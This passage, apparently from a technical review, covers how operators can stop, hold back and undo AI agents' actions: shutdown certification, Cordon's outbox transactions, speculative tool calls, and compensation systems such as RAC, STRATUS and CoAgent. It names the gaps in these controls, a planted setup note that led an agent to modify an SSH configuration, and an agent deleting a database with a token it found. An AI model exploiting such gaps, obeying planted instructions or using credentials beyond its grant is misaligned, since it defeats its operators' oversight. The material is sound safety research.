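The third test in the table matters most for anyone who relies on revoking permissions centrally. Retiring the authorisation prevented new grants, but the effect the worker had already scheduled still went through. Only a fence where the effect occurs stopped it. Khan reached a similar conclusion about late effects inside a single framework.

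A separately written checker reconstructed the decisions from the test records and agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, such as by making a message appear to have been sent after the withdrawal, and the checker rejected all 44 altered versions. They had also recalculated the records' digital fingerprints, so the checker couldn't detect the changes by a mismatched fingerprint alone.

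These results are good evidence that the program follows its design in the chosen cases, but much weaker evidence about real deployments. The tests ran locally, with no outside services, and each "effect" was only an entry in a record. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and defined the correct results. The 17 cases were not a random sample of real shutdowns, so they can't support any estimate of how often the protocol would fail in practice. Even if they had been, a perfect score would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

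The broader claim rests on a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, the protocol never wrongly certifies quiescence. These assumptions include complete mediation, a complete list of services and message routes, and accurate reports from the services. An unlisted route or a fence that let an old permission through would break the guarantee without producing a warning.

A certificate also covers only the authorisation that the operator withdraws. If Crane had withdrawn the PocketOS agent's own authorisation, the certificate could have been correct, but the agent could still have deleted the database with the token it had found, unless he had known to withdraw that token too.

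### Services that give no evidence

The worked example assumed that even the studio supported the protocol. A real studio probably wouldn't, and Zhu and Wang show that no verifier, however clever, can overcome this. Imagine two studios that send identical replies. One has dropped the agent's request, while the other still has it on a list and will confirm it tomorrow. If neither lets outsiders inspect its list or install a fence, a verifier gets the same evidence from both. A verifier that certifies quiescence will be wrong about the second studio, and one that never does will miss the real stop at the first, so the only safe verdict is Indeterminate.

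Who controls the service therefore matters. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share an environment. An organisation has "unilateral reach" over the whole system only in the first kind. The company in the launch example can add fences to its own queue and mailer, but it can only ask the studio to add one or choose a studio that already has one.

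Expiring permissions can help with services that won't install a fence. If the booking subagent's 15-minute credential expires at 10:15 and the studio checks it when confirming a reservation, the subagent can't make a new reservation after that time unless someone renews the credential. The company has to be able to rely on that check and on the studio's clock. Expiry doesn't stop a request that the studio accepted at 10:14 and will confirm the next day without checking again. For that request, the company needs a final answer from the studio, whatever its own systems show about the agent.

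## Cordon and holding effects until the whole task is checked

The company would not have to keep asking the studio for a final answer if the booking request had never been sent. SoundGate can hold a request, but it checks each action separately. Cordon, a research system from June 2026, holds a task's outgoing effects until the end and then checks the task as a whole. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls the unit that the system checks a *semantic transaction*. The approach applies Gray's rule of deferring real actions to everything an agent does in a task.

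### Separate copy, outbox and lineage

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. When the model issues a tool call, Cordon attaches it to the current transaction and handles it according to what the call would change.

Local changes go into *shadow state*, a separate copy of the workspace. If the agent edits or deletes a file, only the copy changes. The agent's later reads also use the copy, so it can build on its own work.

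Outgoing effects, such as messages and requests to outside services, go into an *outbox*. Each entry records the destination, the content, an idempotency key and whether the effect is authorised. Entries stay in the outbox until a check is done, whereas Gmail's Undo Send holds an email for a fixed number of seconds.

Cordon tracks which results influenced which later steps, a record that Chen and colleagues call *lineage*. It gives an identifier to every file the agent reads, every command output and every summary, and links each one to any later step that uses it. Cordon builds the record from the tool calls as they happen, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

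At the end of the task, Cordon validates the lineage, the changed files, the outbox and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects. Otherwise, it discards both. If an effect needs a person's approval, Cordon holds it until someone decides.

### The commit rule

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction *T* as

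commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A transaction may commit only if it is valid, its external effects (*E*) are still waiting in the outbox, and Cordon could still undo its local writes (*W*) and deletes (*D*). Meeting all three conditions permits a commit but doesn't force one.

*Cₜ* stands for the constraints at time *t*, which are the user's current intent, the agent's granted authority and the system's policy. The time matters when effects are held for long, because the constraints can change. If the operator approves the invitations at 9:00 and withdraws the approval at 9:40, a task that commits at 10:00 must not send them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) states as a separate requirement that a complete and current authorisation must cover the exact effect at the moment it commits.

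Once Cordon releases an effect, it can only keep a record for anyone who tries to compensate for it. If Cordon crashes during the release, it resends an effect that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### A secret in a summary

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is down. The agent makes four tool calls:

1. It reads the application logs, which happen to contain an API key.
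2. It runs a command that summarises the failures.
3. It writes a note on how to fix them.
4. It prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call.

Each call is reasonable, and someone approving them one at a time would probably approve all four. But together the calls could copy the key from the log into the summary, and then into the message sent to a chat channel.

Cordon puts the note in the separate copy and the message in the outbox. At validation, it traces the message's lineage back to a log containing a secret. If nobody has authorised Slack to receive such material, the transaction is invalid, so Cordon discards the note and never sends the message.

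A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss an encoded or reworded one. Tracking lineage catches those too, because a summary counts as derived from the secret whatever its wording. But a summary that leaves out the key has the same lineage as one that includes it, so Cordon would presumably stop both unless a person or a policy let the harmless one through.

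### Results on 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in coding, incident response, customer support and other office work. Each led to one of five kinds of harm, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. The comparison defences, which included prompt-level guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

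In one workflow, a setup note contained an instruction for the agent to run a routine-looking helper command, which added data to a sensitive SSH configuration file. The request itself didn't reveal this, but Cordon ran the command on the separate copy, detected which file had changed and blocked the change.

Chen and colleagues wrote the 45 workflows themselves, drawing on task patterns from existing benchmarks, and used Cordon's own rules to define a violation. The perfect score therefore shows that Cordon catches the failures it was designed to catch, but not how often those failures occur in real work or how Cordon handles unfamiliar ones. The 14 also pools results from nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows. A company that combined several of them might have stopped more.

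Some serious mistakes break none of these rules. An invitation with the wrong date contains no secret and goes to the right people, so Cordon might well release it. The outbox helps with such errors mainly by giving a person time to notice them.

The rollback test used five scripted runs, with no model involved. In each, an agent took a bad step, the system rolled it back, and a check established whether the work could continue. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with three ways of undoing changes in Git:

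| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover differences | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 trials |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking, and even the more thorough clean-up didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast because it only discards a copy, and the slower work of preparing that copy happens beforehand. The whole cycle of failed step, rollback and check took Cordon 179 ms, against 100 to 111 ms for Git. The test measured how well each method restored local files, which is much easier than retrieving something already sent.

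Cordon didn't noticeably harm ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference that Chen and colleagues treat as noise. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, the success rate was 100% with and without Cordon.

The effect on speed is harder to judge. The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 31.4 seconds when a person approved every flagged action and 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them. Rejection saved time by ending dangerous runs early, which wouldn't happen on harmless tasks.

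### When the next step needs a reply

The studio booking is a problem for Cordon, as it was for Gray's rule. The request would stay in the outbox until the task finished, but the task couldn't finish without the studio's reply.

This deadlock also occurs in other systems that use transactions. *Remote Procedure Call (RPC) Within Transactions* gives the example of a program that requests a number from another machine and uses it to choose which entry in a list to change. The program can't send the request until the transaction is certain to succeed, but whether it succeeds may depend on the reply. One option is to prohibit such requests inside transactions.

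Cordon has no general way to handle requests whose replies the agent needs during the task. Chen and colleagues count a network request as an external effect, so under a strict reading of the commit rule, even a web search would wait in the outbox and return nothing. Their prototype is more permissive. It blocks network access for commands by default, but if a tool declares that it needs the network, the prototype routes its traffic through a proxy that allows only listed hosts and logs what goes out. The agent can then get its reply, but the request presumably reaches the service before validation. That is usually acceptable for a search, but it means a booking takes effect before the task has been checked.

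Chen and colleagues let a new transaction begin when the task or the agent's authority changes, but they don't propose starting one because the agent needs a reply. The τ-bench result doesn't settle the matter either. Agents in that benchmark have to talk with a simulated customer, so their messages must have reached it before the task ended, but a chat reply is a much simpler case than a booking.

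*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles more of these cases by treating reversible and irreversible effects differently. In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday. The Atomix system sends the hotel, flight and car reservations immediately and gives the agent the providers' real confirmations. If a later step fails, the system cancels the reservations, possibly for a fee. It holds the confirmation email, which it couldn't take back, and gives the agent only a notice that the email is queued.

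Applied to the launch, this approach gives three different answers:

| What the next step needs | Example | Can the effect wait until the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the recipient | Invitations | Yes |
| The result of a reversible action | Studio booking | No, but the agent can book now and cancel later |
| A reply to an irreversible action | Email asking a speaker which time suits | No, so the task needs an earlier commit |

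Atomix depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 500 attempts to send an email from a task that then failed or was cancelled. Atomix stopped every email. When they deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 emails were sent.

Booking early also affects outsiders before anyone has checked the action. The studio might turn away another customer and then receive a cancellation. A provisional reservation would avoid some of this, because the agent would get its answer but could delay the final booking until the rest of the task has been checked. Database researchers call this pattern *try-confirm-cancel*. It works only where the service offers provisional reservations.

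### What several commits lose

If the agent has to email a speaker and wait for an answer, it needs at least two commits, one to send the question and another for the work that follows. Mohammadi and colleagues expect this, and their usual unit is one phase of an agent's work, larger than a single call but smaller than a long workflow.

If a task is split into parts that commit separately, a failure partway through can leave some effects already released. Suppose a task has four parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing. About 19% of such tasks fail, whether they commit once at the end or after each part. With one commit at the end, none of the failed tasks has released anything. With a commit after each part, about 14% of all tasks stop after releasing some of their effects, which someone then has to cancel or compensate for.

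It also shortens the time a person has to catch a mistake. Suppose the agent queues the invitations 10 minutes into an hour-long task, and a reviewer takes 12 minutes on average to notice an error. Under the constant-rate model used earlier for held emails, the reviewer would catch about 98% of errors with a single commit at the end, but about 57% with a commit at minute 20.

The check can also become weaker. Suppose the agent in the outage example summarises the log in one transaction and sends the Slack message in the next. If the second transaction starts with an empty lineage record, the summary looks like ordinary text. The runtime would have to carry the record across the commit to detect the leak.

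Even a single commit can partly fail when it releases several effects from the outbox. The mail service may accept the invitations just before the press service rejects the announcement. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this, because the outside services would have to take part in a shared commit procedure, and most don't offer one. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) likewise says that an outbox can stage effects and help prevent duplicates, but can't guarantee that effects at different services each happen exactly once. It therefore makes sense to release the most easily reversed effects first and the irreversible ones last.

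Small commits do have advantages. A failure near the end of a three-hour transaction can lose almost all of its work. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that avoids this by committing after each cycle of exploring, executing and validating. If a cycle fails, the agent discards and retries only that cycle, and later steps build only on validated results. The system scored 10.6% better than the best competing agents, which included Claude Code.

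Frequent commits suit data analysis because the agent mostly changes its own workspace, where a premature commit affects nobody else. For an agent that writes to customers, it is safer to commit early only when the next step needs a reply.

### Running likely tool calls early

Some developers hold effects as part of making agents faster. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a tool to finish or for the user to finish speaking. *Speculative* systems use that time to run tool calls the agent will probably need, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. This is safe only if the discarded calls changed nothing outside the system, so these systems must also decide which calls to hold.

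Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, built such a system for uses like voice assistants, where a pause of more than a second feels unnatural. If someone says "Text Anna that I'm running late", the agent can look up Anna's number before the sentence is over. The agent doesn't send the text until the user has finished and the model has either moved on to a new tool call or paused. Until then the model can change or remove the message, for example if the user adds "no, text Ben". The method made cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy, and small models 1.6 to 2.2 times faster.

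Coding agents can run more calls early because much of what they do stays in files. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs predicted commands in private copies of the workspace, much like Cordon's. When the agent issues a command, the system checks that it matches the prediction and that the files the early run read haven't changed since. It commits the result only if both checks pass, and in the order the agent intended. It never runs network sends or other irreversible calls early. Agents finished 1.27 to 1.35 times faster, and an audit of 4,010 validation records found no wrongly accepted results.

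Other designs draw much the same boundary. *AOSpec* (2026) lets a call with side effects run early only if a sandbox can isolate them. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a weaker model takes read-only actions but stops before any action that changes something, so that a stronger model can review its progress. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) assumes that early calls have no external effects, and lists dry runs, rollback and human confirmation as possible safeguards when they do.

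A system's confidence in its guess is not enough to make running a risky call early safe. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation that guessed each call from the user's last use of the same tool. Running every guess early caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream of 400 calls. Requiring high confidence reduced this to 40. Holding every call labelled as irreversible reduced it to zero but delayed about 41 correct calls.

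The zero follows from the rule, provided the labels are correct, because a call that doesn't run early can't do harm early. The 40 is more informative. Confidence failed because a wrong guess can look almost identical to a right one. For instance, a request to pay last month's supplier closely resembles one to pay this month's.

These holds are much weaker than Cordon's. They end once the system confirms that the agent has chosen to make the call, often within seconds, and nobody checks whether the call is correct. A launch agent with the wrong date would confirm its 200 invitations immediately, leaving the operator almost no time to stop them.

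Reading can have effects too. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) describes a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. While preparing the answer, the agent searches for available apartments and looks up personal loan rates, in case the user asks about them next. It never uses those results, but the companies that received the searches now have a record suggesting the user may be short of money.

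In a test with 30 tasks, an AI model given only what the outside services received could identify a sensitive fact about the user 44% of the time when the agent made no early calls, and 97% when it did. Allowing only read-only calls left the figure at 97%. Rewording sensitive queries before sending them cut it to 53%, and answering them from a local source cut it to 42%. Discarding a search result doesn't take back the query, so any privacy check has to happen before the query is sent.

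## Undo and compensation in STRATUS, CoAgent and other agent systems

Cordon can discard an effect only while it is still in the outbox. If an agent has already booked a studio because its next step needed the result, a later failure leaves a booking that someone has to cancel. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published the standard method for this in 1987 and called it a *saga*. A saga splits a long task into steps that each commit separately, and pairs every step with a compensating step. When a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

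*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) labels the steps *T*₁, *T*₂, and so on, and the compensating steps *C*₁, *C*₂, and so on. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

### A trip with one failed booking

Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a train for the same trip. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but the rental company has no cars left.

| Step | Payment | Result | Compensating step |
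|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | $400, taken immediately | Booked | Cancel, for a $60 fee |
| 2. Hotel | $300, authorised now and captured at 6 PM | Booked | Cancel, then void or refund the payment |
| 3. Rental car | $150 | Failed | Not needed |
| 4. Train | $40 | Never started | Not needed |

The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline refunds $340, so the traveller ends up $60 poorer with no trip. That may be acceptable, but it doesn't restore the original state.

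How the hotel returns the money depends on the time. An *authorisation* reserves money on the customer's card, and a *capture* collects it. Before 6 PM the hotel can *void* the authorisation, which releases the reserved money before any has moved. After 6 PM it has to send a *refund*, a separate payment back to the customer that may take days to arrive. In the terms used earlier, a void cancels the charge and a refund compensates for it.

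If an agent stores "void the payment" as its compensating step at 2 PM, that step will no longer work at 7 PM. A safer step tries the void and requests a refund if the hotel has already captured the payment. Checking the payment's status first is less reliable, because the hotel could capture the payment between the check and the void.

The order of the bookings also affects the cost. If the hotel, car and train bookings each have an independent 5% chance of failing, an agent that books the flight first has to cancel it on about 14% of trips, at an average cost of about $8.60 per trip. Booking the flight last avoids the cancellation fee, but the flight might sell out in the meantime.

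A saga also assumes that a failed step had no effect. *UndoBench* (2026) describes a fault in which an action succeeds but the reply gets lost. If that happened when the rental company charged the card, the agent would record a failure and never ask for a refund.

### GoEx and undo after the fact

UC Berkeley researchers built GoEx, an early undo system for language models. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people find it easier to judge an action's result than to check its code beforehand. GoEx therefore carries out the action and lets the user keep or undo the result.

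Developers can give GoEx a list of actions and their undos, or let the model write an undo itself. Writing one takes more than finding a function with the opposite name. To reverse sending a Slack message, for example, the undo has to call the delete function and also delete the right number of messages. GoEx records whether each new undo worked so that it can reuse the good ones, and Patil and colleagues wrote that "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". But a single error could do permanent damage if it involves a company's only copy of its data.

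For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo. It can hold a transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can commit the change immediately and rely on an undo written by the model. GoEx first tests this undo in an isolated container, on a miniature database that the model also writes, so the same oversight can affect both the undo and its test. Suppose deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. If the customer in the miniature database has no orders, an undo that restores only the customer will still pass the test.

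GoEx limits the damage from actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, by restricting the agent's access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies only the credentials for that service. An agent asked to send a Slack message can't access the user's bank account, but it can still send the message to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how often the model's undos worked.

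### SagaLLM and the record of past actions

SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, adapts the saga to tasks that a language model plans. In their main example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne in five steps. If a booking fails, SagaLLM runs the compensating steps, including paying any cancellation fees, and a model replans the affected part of the trip.

SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions outside the model's context, and a graph of which steps depend on which. Chang and Geng tested the approach in March 2025 on four planning problems, comparing it with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 working alone. In one problem, a driver, Pat, is collecting wedding guests from Boston's airport when an accident at 1 PM triples travel times in the area. DeepSeek R1's revised plan sends Pat to the airport at 1:05 PM, although Pat had already arrived there by 12:40 under the original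 schedule. A model that loses track of completed actions could also cancel a booking that doesn't exist or leave a real one in place.

An accurate log makes the calculation simple. If Pat has driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey, only the remaining 30 minutes triple, so the whole drive takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

These tests are better evidence for keeping a log than for compensation. Chang and Geng show individual plans without giving success rates, and o1 also found a workable plan after the accident. None of the four problems required the system to cancel a real booking.

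### Robust Agent Compensation

A traditional saga needs its steps defined in advance, but an agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles this by building the list of compensations as the agent works. The software, also called RAC, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call.

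When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then uses a model to check whether another tool could do the job. If neither works, RAC uses the log to compensate for all the completed calls, reversing each call before the ones it depended on. It then updates the agent's context with an account of what happened. Without that account, the agent might, for instance, charge a customer a fee for a flight change that RAC had already reversed.

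To cancel a flight, RAC needs the name of the tool that cancels flights and the location of the confirmation number. Developers can specify both in the agent's settings, or name the cancellation tool in the booking tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a model to work them out.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, an ordinary LangGraph agent, and the same LangGraph agent with recovery instructions in its prompt. All four used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, an agent could succeed by declining the task and leaving no side effects. SagaLLM succeeded 100% of the time and RAC 99%, but SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC took 58 seconds and SagaLLM took 32.

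Three further tasks included failures that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Each system attempted each task three times:

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the breakdowns are permanent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

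The flight task is the most direct test of compensation, because the agent must cancel two flights it has already booked. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three times. They suspect hallucination, but three attempts are too few to tell.

Automatic compensation can run far more often than needed. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown task without the usual limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With real bookings, each of those could have cost a fee. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves, after they couldn't get the published code to run and its developers didn't reply.

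### STRATUS and failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repairs cloud systems after a failure, so the main danger is that a repair makes things worse. It divides the work among four agents. One detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it leaves the system in a worse state.

STRATUS measures the severity of a state *s* as

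μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the changes if severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while a service is offline, then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. When the upgrade uses a faulty software image, severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent restores the original state.

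STRATUS's undo agent keeps the changes in a stack and reverses the latest one first. This suits Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, because Kubernetes continually adjusts the machines to match a written description of their intended setup. Restoring the old description therefore reverses most changes. STRATUS either refuses commands that can't be undone or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

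STRATUS's success rate at repairs was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. This held with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to undo, because an agent that can return to its starting point can safely try another repair. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists rollback among the field's recommended practices but cautions that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

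Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never rises above its starting level in any state that other agents can see, but customers can still see the states in between. If the faulty upgrade takes a shop's checkout page offline for four minutes, restoring the old version won't bring back the lost orders. Severity also covers only what the monitoring measures, so a repair that deleted old invoices without setting off an alert could pass the check.

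The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces the second condition with a lock, which makes other agents wait.

### CoAgent and the three parts of a tool

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents change the same live system at once. In the paper's example, a faulty update has given several services in a cluster the wrong software image. One agent repairs the services while another sets up a trial copy of one of them. The second agent copies the service's faulty image before the first repairs it. The first agent has already listed the services to fix, so it leaves the new copy alone. Both agents report success, but the trial copy still has the faulty image and will later serve real customers.

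CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. They run at the same time, but the final result must be the same as if they had run one after another in order of rank. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, whose model decides what to fix.

CoAgent sometimes has to undo a change to apply another one first. Suppose the agent ranked first should raise a $100 price by 10%, and the agent ranked second should then add $5, giving $115. If the $5 increase arrives first, adding 10% to the new price gives $115.50. CoAgent instead removes the $5, applies the 10% increase and adds the $5 again.

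To make this possible, every tool that changes something has three parts:

1. *Prepare* runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need.
2. *Exec* carries out the action.
3. *Reverse* is a script that uses the saved material to restore the earlier state.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the need for the first part with DROP DATABASE, the command that deletes a database. Prepare exports the structure of the tables and all their rows, and reverse loads them back in. Without that export, a model asked to undo the deletion could recreate a database with the same name, but it would be empty. Much smaller changes can also destroy the information that an undo needs. An agent that has increased the number of servers to eight can't restore the old number unless something recorded it. Undoing the creation of a file is easier, because the agent only needs to know the file's name.

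Saving a copy takes time and storage, and CoAgent deletes the copy when the agent finishes and its session commits, which may be before anyone has looked at the work. An operator who wants to use these copies for recall would need to keep them longer and, as the PocketOS deletion showed, store them where the agent can't access them.

### Tools with no inverse

Some tools, such as those that send external email or make payments, can't have a reverse script. CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and refuses calls to them until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead.

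Suppose the launch has a scheduling agent ranked first, a web agent second and a mail agent third. The mail agent can write the invitations but can't send them until the other two have committed. If the scheduling agent corrects the date to 16 June before then, the mail agent learns of the change in time to fix the invitations.

The hold depends entirely on the ranking. If the mail agent ranked first, it could send all 200 invitations immediately, because it would have no earlier agent to wait for. The hold prevents conflicts between agents but doesn't give a person time to review the emails, so an operator who wants a review still needs an approval step or a timed delay.

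RAC takes a riskier approach and treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error would interfere with harmless operations, such as printing text, for which no "unprint" exists. But an email tool has no inverse either, so a rollback could appear complete while the email remained in someone's inbox. Requiring developers to mark each tool as harmless, compensable or irreversible would avoid confusing irreversible tools with harmless ones.

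### What the CoAgent experiments measured

For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a simulated office and five from AIOpsLab, and paired each with a task that conflicted with it. They ran every pair ten times with each coordination method, using DeepSeek v4 flash.

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of the accuracy of running the agents one at a time, while finishing 1.4 times as fast and using 15% more tokens. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Locking shared data was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time, because the agents often waited for each other. Aborting and restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 83% more tokens.

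In the example with the faulty image, CoAgent took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one at a time. The second agent learned of the repair and corrected its trial copy with one command, so CoAgent didn't need to undo anything. The overall results cover both such notifications and actual undos, and Lyu and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for the reverse scripts.

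In a second experiment, CoAgent started with no tools, and a model built them as the agents needed them. Over 71 cloud tasks, the model built 25 tools. Twelve of these could change the system, and all 12 had a reverse script that could run, though a script can run without restoring everything. CoAgent completed 63 tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool list, which gave agents hints about what to check.

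### Failed and incorrect undos

A compensating step can itself fail. The hotel's website may be down, or the deadline for free cancellation may have passed. If each compensating step has an independent 95% chance of working, a saga with ten completed steps reverses all of them only about 60% of the time. One retry per step would raise this to about 97.5% if the retries were also independent, but retrying won't help once a deadline has passed.

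The systems handle failed undos, and the effects of an undo on other work, in different ways:

| System | If an undo might fail or be wrong | If other work depends on the undone step |
|---|---|---|
| GoEx | Tests undos written by the model and asks the user to confirm | Proposes grouping actions that should be undone together |
| SagaLLM | Has separate agents check the restored state | Uses its dependency graph to compensate for the dependent steps |
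| RAC | Stops and sends the user an error | Compensates for the dependent steps first |
| STRATUS | Refuses actions without an undo and assumes the undo is exact | Lets only one agent make changes at a time |
| CoAgent | Relies on the reverse script prepared with the tool | Notifies the affected agents, which repair their own work |

RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback as soon as one compensation fails. In the trip example, a fault on the hotel's website would leave the flight booked too, even though the airline could have cancelled it. It would be better to still run every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one, then give the user a list of the actions that haven't been undone. Each retry should also carry an idempotency key so that the hotel doesn't pay the same refund twice.

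There is little evidence on whether models choose the right compensations. Perera and colleagues ran RAC on seven planning problems with compensations that people had specified and with ones that a model had found. Both versions succeeded in all 21 runs. But with the model's choices, RAC recorded compensations on only one of the seven problems, so most of those runs didn't test the choices.

An inverse that was correct when the agent saved it can also be wrong by the time the system runs it. Suppose an agent changes a price from $10 to $12 and saves "set the price to $10" as the undo. A colleague then raises the price to $15. Running the undo would erase the colleague's change. STRATUS's lock keeps its own agents from causing this problem, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a human engineer from doing so. A safer undo first checks that the price is still $12 and requests help if it isn't.

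### Undoing a step that another agent has used

One agent may withdraw a result after another agent has acted on it. For example, the booking subagent may cancel the studio after the web subagent has put the studio's address on the launch page. Database systems handle this with a *cascading abort*, which cancels a transaction and everything that relied on it.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested this approach with agents whose supervisor sometimes withdrew a plan. The software tracked which work relied on the plan and aborted that work too. Supervisors withdrew plans in 120 sessions across three model families. No work based on a withdrawn plan survived in those sessions, whereas such work survived in all 120 without the tracking.

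Khan points out that a cascading abort assumes every effect can be undone, which isn't true of emails and payments. The web subagent can take the address off the page, but if the mail agent has sent it to 200 guests, the company needs to send a correction. CoAgent's hold would prevent this if the mail agent ranked after the booking subagent. If RAC had no compensation listed for the email tool, it would cancel the studio booking without reporting the invitations.

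CoAgent's notifications often preserve more work than a cascading abort. For example, an agent that has built a whole launch page needs to change only the address. However, CoAgent relies on the agent's judgement, which was wrong in five of the 100 runs, whereas an abort removes everything that depended on the withdrawn step.

### How many systems offer rollback

These systems are exceptions. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, covers 435 works, of which only 27 (about 6%) have a rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The low figure is unlikely to come from searching only mainstream work on memory, because most rounds of the literature search targeted topics such as rollback and deletion. However, many of the works are about memory rather than outside actions, so the 6% isn't an estimate of how many agents in use can undo their actions.

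The exact number is also uncertain. When two people independently classified a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. But rollback would still be far less common than retrieval even if the count were several times higher.

None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds after a corruption, how much data it loses or what it costs. The count also combines three abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an effect that has reached the outside world. The survey describes the last as the rarest but doesn't count it separately.

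## Rating actions by reversibility and planning around it

Few systems can undo what an agent has done, so it helps to know before an action whether anyone could reverse it. An operator could then let the agent make reversible changes freely and require approval for the rest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a rating scheme for this purpose and applies it to several hundred real tools.

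### Five classes

The scheme, called Reversibility Classes, sorts tool calls by how well someone could recover from them:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Show changes waiting to be committed in Git |
| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Commit changes in Git |
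| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove changes from Git's waiting area |
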